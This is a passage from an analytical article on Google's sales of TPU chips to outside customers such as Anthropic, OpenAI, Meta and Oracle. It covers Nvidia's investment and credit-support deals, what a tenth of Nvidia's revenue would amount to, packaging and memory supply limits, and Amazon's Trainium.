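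Nvidia announced its partnership with Anthropic on 18 November 2025, six days before that story, so the deal can't have been a reaction to it. But the deal came only weeks after Anthropic said it would use up to one million TPUs. The sequence was similar with OpenAI. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs, and OpenAI soon said it had no active plans to use them in its products. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Nvidia "sprang into action" and that a new deal followed. The order of events is consistent with TPUs having prompted the deals, but doesn't prove that they did. Nvidia had other reasons to invest, because OpenAI was also turning to AMD and designing its own chip with Broadcom.

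Nvidia, by contrast, presented the Anthropic partnership as a collaboration on design and engineering, Fortune (2025) reported, and Kress said at the time that Nvidia would "continue to invest strategically" while staying disciplined about cash. On the call that week, Huang pointed out that nearly all the leading AI companies were already Nvidia customers.

The sums reported in 2026 are much larger. According to Parekh, Nvidia agreed in August to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for the financing of an OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips. He also writes that Huang put OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia servers at roughly $600 billion through 2030, which is about five quarters of Nvidia's total revenue at its current rate. Both figures are secondhand and less certain than numbers from a company filing. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and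 customers at $540 billion in November, which is large enough to include the Ohio guarantee but does not confirm it.

Credit support usually means that a company promises to cover some of a borrower's payments if the borrower can't make them, so lenders charge less interest. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point, the project would save $1 billion a year. That would reduce the cost to OpenAI of using Nvidia's chips without Nvidia cutting their price. But if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would owe money to the lenders just as it lost one of its biggest customers.

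These deals have not kept Nvidia's customers away from TPUs, if that was their purpose. Anthropic has since committed to long leases of TPU systems, and within about two months of the Ohio agreement, OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy TPUs.

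## What the sales mean for the market in AI chips

In the year after The Information's story, Anthropic signed long leases for TPU systems, Oracle agreed to put TPUs in its cloud, and Nvidia's revenue still doubled. Those facts fit three views of where the market is going. Google may be becoming a lasting second supplier. Nvidia may keep its position because customers want more chips than anyone can make. Or the buyers may gain most, because they can use TPUs to get better terms from Nvidia even if they install very few.

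### The case for each view

The main reason to expect Google to last as a supplier is that it needs TPUs for Gemini and its cloud, and would make them even if nobody else bought them. A bad year for outside sales would therefore not end the program, though it might end a chip startup's. Peddie writes in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google went from one new TPU every two years to two in a single year, and that Amin Vahdat, who leads its AI infrastructure, expects the pace to increase. Google also no longer depends on Broadcom alone. According to Jon Peddie Research, MediaTek now coordinates some of the manufacturing, while Google keeps control of the architecture. Customers are making multi-year commitments. Parekh reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom.

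The argument that Nvidia can withstand Google's TPU sales rests on the shortage of AI chips. Kress told investors on Nvidia's November earnings call that hyperscalers and neoclouds were using all the Nvidia capacity they had, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper GPUs, which date from 2022, were paying up to twice the original price. In such a market, a company that gets TPUs still wants every GPU it can find. Kress also expected the leading AI labs, where Google has found its largest TPU customers, to provide only about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue this year. Three weeks after news of OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

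When Meta signed its rental deal in February, SiliconANGLE (2026) argued that a company that can make chipmakers compete for its business may get better prices. The buyer only has to spend enough on engineers and software to convince Nvidia that it could move much of its work to TPUs, even if it moves little. A 5% discount on $50 billion of GPUs would save $2.5 billion, which would pay for a very large engineering team even if the company never ordered a TPU.

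Nvidia's accounts show little sign of such discounts. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 73.4% in the quarter before the TPU report and 74.8% a year later. It expects 71% to 72% in the current quarter, but Shilov links its new pricing strategy to rising costs, which suggests higher prices rather than lower ones. According to the summary published with the translated call, Nvidia also charges all customers the same prices, though management did not rule out adjusting them in response to competition.

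Large customers can still gain in ways that gross margin may not capture, such as investments and credit support. If OpenAI did save 30% on its Nvidia chips, as SemiAnalysis estimated, much of the saving probably came from such deals, which a bank buying a few racks lacks the leverage to negotiate.

### What a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would be

The reported remark by Google Cloud executives about capturing 10% of Nvidia's revenue came without a year, and the year makes a large difference.

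| Period | Nvidia's revenue | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to October 2025 | about $187 billion | $19 billion |
| Fiscal year to January 2026 | $216 billion | $22 billion |
| Four quarters to October 2026 | $362 billion | $36 billion |
| Fiscal year to January 2028, on Nvidia's forecast | about $741 billion | $74 billion |

The middle rows come from the annual and quarterly results that Nvidia published in 2026, including those for the first two quarters of its current fiscal year. The last row assumes that Nvidia takes in the $130 billion it expects this quarter, which would bring the fiscal year's total to about $424 billion, and then grows by 75%. In that case, to reach a tenth in 2027, Google would have to sell about four times as much as it would have needed to when the executives made the remark.

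Google's sales of TPU systems are still small compared with Nvidia's revenue. Alphabet has not disclosed a figure, but the rough estimate of $3 billion for the third quarter of 2026 would be less than 3% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Even $6 billion, which is close to the highest figure consistent with Google Cloud's results, would be about 5%.

Counting every payment for TPUs would make the total much larger. Anthropic's leases alone average about $32 billion a year, nearly a tenth of Nvidia's revenue over the past four quarters, but they run through Broadcom, so it is unclear how much of the money reaches Google. Parekh puts Anthropic's total bet on TPUs at roughly $400 billion. That figure is loose because it includes $114.5 billion promised to Google Cloud, some of which may pay for other things, and at least $125 billion that Anthropic estimates it *could* spend between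 2028 and 2031.

Nowak's forecast of 24 August 2026 would take Google past the 10% mark, since his $84 billion for 2027 is about 11% of what Nvidia now expects for nearly the same period. The forecast assumes that Google can deliver more than ten times as many gigawatts of systems in 2027 as in the second half of 2026. Average quarterly sales would have to be about seven times the $3 billion estimate. Some of the 2027 sales are already under contract, since Ashkenazi said Google would book most of its hardware orders that year. For 2028, Nowak forecasts $108 billion, while a chart in Parekh's newsletter gives another analyst's estimate of $138 billion.

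With a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, Google would make much less than a tenth of Nvidia's profit. At Nowak's 30% margin, Google would make a gross profit of about $25 billion on $84 billion of sales. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 72% to 73% for that year, which would give it a gross profit of around $540 billion, more than 20 times Google's.

Nvidia's data center business took in $107.6 billion last quarter, so it probably received at least 95% of what customers spent on AI hardware from Nvidia and Google. Its share of the whole market would be somewhat lower, because AMD, Amazon and others also sell AI hardware.

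Revenue understates how many TPUs are in use. Google keeps most of them, so they never appear as sales, and Broadcom may book the revenue from some of the rest. Nvidia's margin is also so high that a dollar spent with Nvidia buys much less hardware than a dollar spent on TPUs. If Nowak's forecast and margin are right, the TPU systems Google sells in 2027 will cost about $59 billion to produce, compared with roughly $200 billion for everything Nvidia sells. Google's outside sales would then be nearly 30% of Nvidia's by production cost, but only 11% by revenue.

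### What limits the supply of TPUs

Producing that much hardware would put Google in direct competition with Nvidia for parts. Both companies' chips go through much the same steps. TSMC makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacking memory chips so that data can move in and out faster. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside several of these stacks on a base with very fine wiring, because the connections on an ordinary circuit board would be too slow. TSMC also does much of this packaging. A shortage at any step delays the finished chips.

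Google ordered packaging for three million TPUs from Intel because demand had outgrown TSMC's packaging capacity, according to an earlier ServerNews story linked in the outlet's *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

Nvidia is bidding for the same inputs with far more money. By November it had made $390 billion in purchase commitments, more than its revenue over the previous four quarters. It was also adding suppliers of packaging and of substrates, the boards beneath the packaged chips. Long commitments give a supplier a reason to build new plants, but they also reserve much of the output before anyone else can bid for it. Google can make similar commitments, backed by its own large and predictable demand.

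In the short run, TPU sales mostly change who gets the scarce parts. Packaging a TPU instead of a GPU doesn't change the total number of AI chips. Intel's packaging does increase the total, but each TPU it packages still needs a processor and memory, which are also scarce. This is good evidence that Nvidia will lose few sales over the next year or two.

The current sales don't show whether Google will last as a supplier, even if they grow as fast as Nowak expects. Some customers take TPUs only because they can't get enough GPUs. If GPUs became easy to buy, those customers could go back to the chips their engineers already know, and Google would have to keep them on price and performance alone. Nvidia would also have more reason to cut its prices.

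### How Google divides its TPUs

Google has to divide the TPUs it gets among its own models, its cloud customers and the companies that want to own the chips. On Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, Pichai said the first priority was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier", as Ghoshal reports. Google was keeping most TPUs for its own use or for rental, and would increase sales as demand and its own constraints allowed.

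Some critics think Google should keep more of its TPUs because they believe it has fallen behind its competitors in AI partly by selling chips that its own researchers could use. SemiAnalysis argued in a November 2025 article that companies with better infrastructure have an advantage in deploying AI and expanding its use. If so, Google is selling some of its advantage to its rivals, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly with Gemini. Google's researchers also reportedly have to queue for TPUs, which fits the criticism.

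In an interview at a conference in New York on 1 December 2026, Vahdat denied that the sales were the reason Google had fallen behind, according to 金融界's *谷歌AI基础设施首席技术官否认对外出售TPU是落后原因，称将签更多这类分销合作* (2026). He reportedly said that keeping the company's AI research at the frontier remained the main goal. The Chinese site labels its article as AI-generated from third-party data, so his exact wording is uncertain. He apparently gave no figures for how many TPUs go to research and how many to customers.

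His comments on electricity may be the better defense. He said Google would be much better off if it had to predict its needs only 12 or 18 months ahead, instead of 24, 36 or even 48, and that it was concentrating on getting power sooner. If Google is short of power, its researchers lose nothing when it sells chips it could not have run. But the packaging order with Intel suggests that chips have been scarce too. Google is probably short of both, at different times and in different places.

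Google also has a financial reason to sell TPUs, because each sale brings in cash it can spend on its own data centers. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative, according to Parekh.

Vahdat expects more agreements like those with Oracle and Crux AI. He said that Google will not be the only distributor of the technology and needs such partners, according to a report of the same interview by the Chinese news service Cailian Press (新浪网, *谷歌基础设施负责人*, 2026). Each new distributor would reach more customers but would also have to compete for chips with Google's own teams and companies that had already ordered.

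### Buying chips from a competitor

Pichai has told investors that Google's own frontier models come first, which is a worry for anyone who depends on TPUs. Meta competes with Google in advertising and AI models, OpenAI in AI models, and Oracle in cloud computing. In a shortage, Google could supply itself first and leave a rival waiting for the next generation of chips. This would not require bad faith, since Google has already disclosed its priorities.

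Customers also face less dramatic risks. Google designs TPUs for Gemini, and another company's models may need a different design. Google also learns from an order roughly how much computing a rival plans to have, and when. Once a company has rewritten its code for TPUs, Google could raise the price of the next generation, although open-source software and the option of returning to GPUs limit the increase.

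Ownership removes some of these risks because Google can't take back a machine it has sold, whereas it can decline to renew a rental contract. The customer would still need repairs and software updates, so buying gives it a few years to find another supplier rather than complete independence.

OpenAI uses or has ordered chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and it expects to deploy its own chip, made with Broadcom, by the end of 2026. A dispute with Google would therefore reduce its capacity but not shut it down. Parekh notes that OpenAI has advertised a job leading the tuning of its most advanced models for TPUs, covering both training and inference. That suggests it wants to use TPUs for serious work, because a company that only wanted leverage in negotiations with Nvidia would have less need to train on them.

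Oracle has a different reason to buy TPUs, which is to keep work that it could otherwise lose to Google Cloud. It is buying the chips and will offer them to large customers that it shares with Google, according to Parekh, who cites The Information. *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (Hale, 2026) describes Oracle's agreement as the first to bring TPUs to a rival cloud. Oracle has to pay a competitor for the hardware, and it takes on the risk that the customers leave before the chips have earned back their cost.

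Meta can use TPUs to supplement its GPUs. It already serves some models on TPUs, and on the November call Kress said Meta planned to deploy more of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for its AI agents. If Google's terms get worse, Meta can stop ordering TPUs, as long as it keeps enough GPUs for its most important services.

Nvidia isn't a neutral supplier either. It publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, and in September it agreed to buy the model library Hugging Face. It invests in some of its customers and rents capacity from others. TrendForce, citing a September 2025 story by The Information, writes that Nvidia signed a $1.5 billion agreement to lease about 18,000 GPUs from Lambda over four years. Lambda later turned down Google's TPUs. A neocloud with Nvidia as both its supplier and a major customer has a strong reason to keep using Nvidia's chips.

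It makes practical sense for the largest AI companies to rely on several chip suppliers at once. This gives Google a real chance to become a lasting supplier, but it also limits how much any single customer will buy from it. Anthropic, the biggest known TPU customer, also uses Nvidia's and Amazon's chips, and The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a chip of its own.

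### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon is making a similar move with Trainium, the AI accelerator it designed for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) describes both companies as cloud providers that are widening the supply of their own chips. Anthropic uses both Trainium and TPUs, and OpenAI has also turned to Amazon's chips.

Google appears to be ahead of the other hyperscalers. In September, Kurian told the Goldman Sachs conference that Google's TPU business was twice the size of the nearest hyperscaler's chip business, according to ServerNews. He presumably meant Amazon, which analysts place ahead of Microsoft in selling AI chips to outside customers. It is unclear from the quoted claim whether he was including rentals. Google and Amazon both rent out far more chips than they sell, so the comparison is weak evidence about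 sales for customers' own data centers.

Microsoft developed its Maia chips, and Meta its MTIA accelerators, mainly for their own services. These chips can still reduce orders for Nvidia, because work that Meta runs on an MTIA chip no longer needs a GPU, but they don't give a bank or a smaller AI company anything new to buy. Among large AI companies, Google has gone furthest in turning an in-house chip into a merchant chip, and Amazon is the hyperscaler most likely to compete with it for the same customers.
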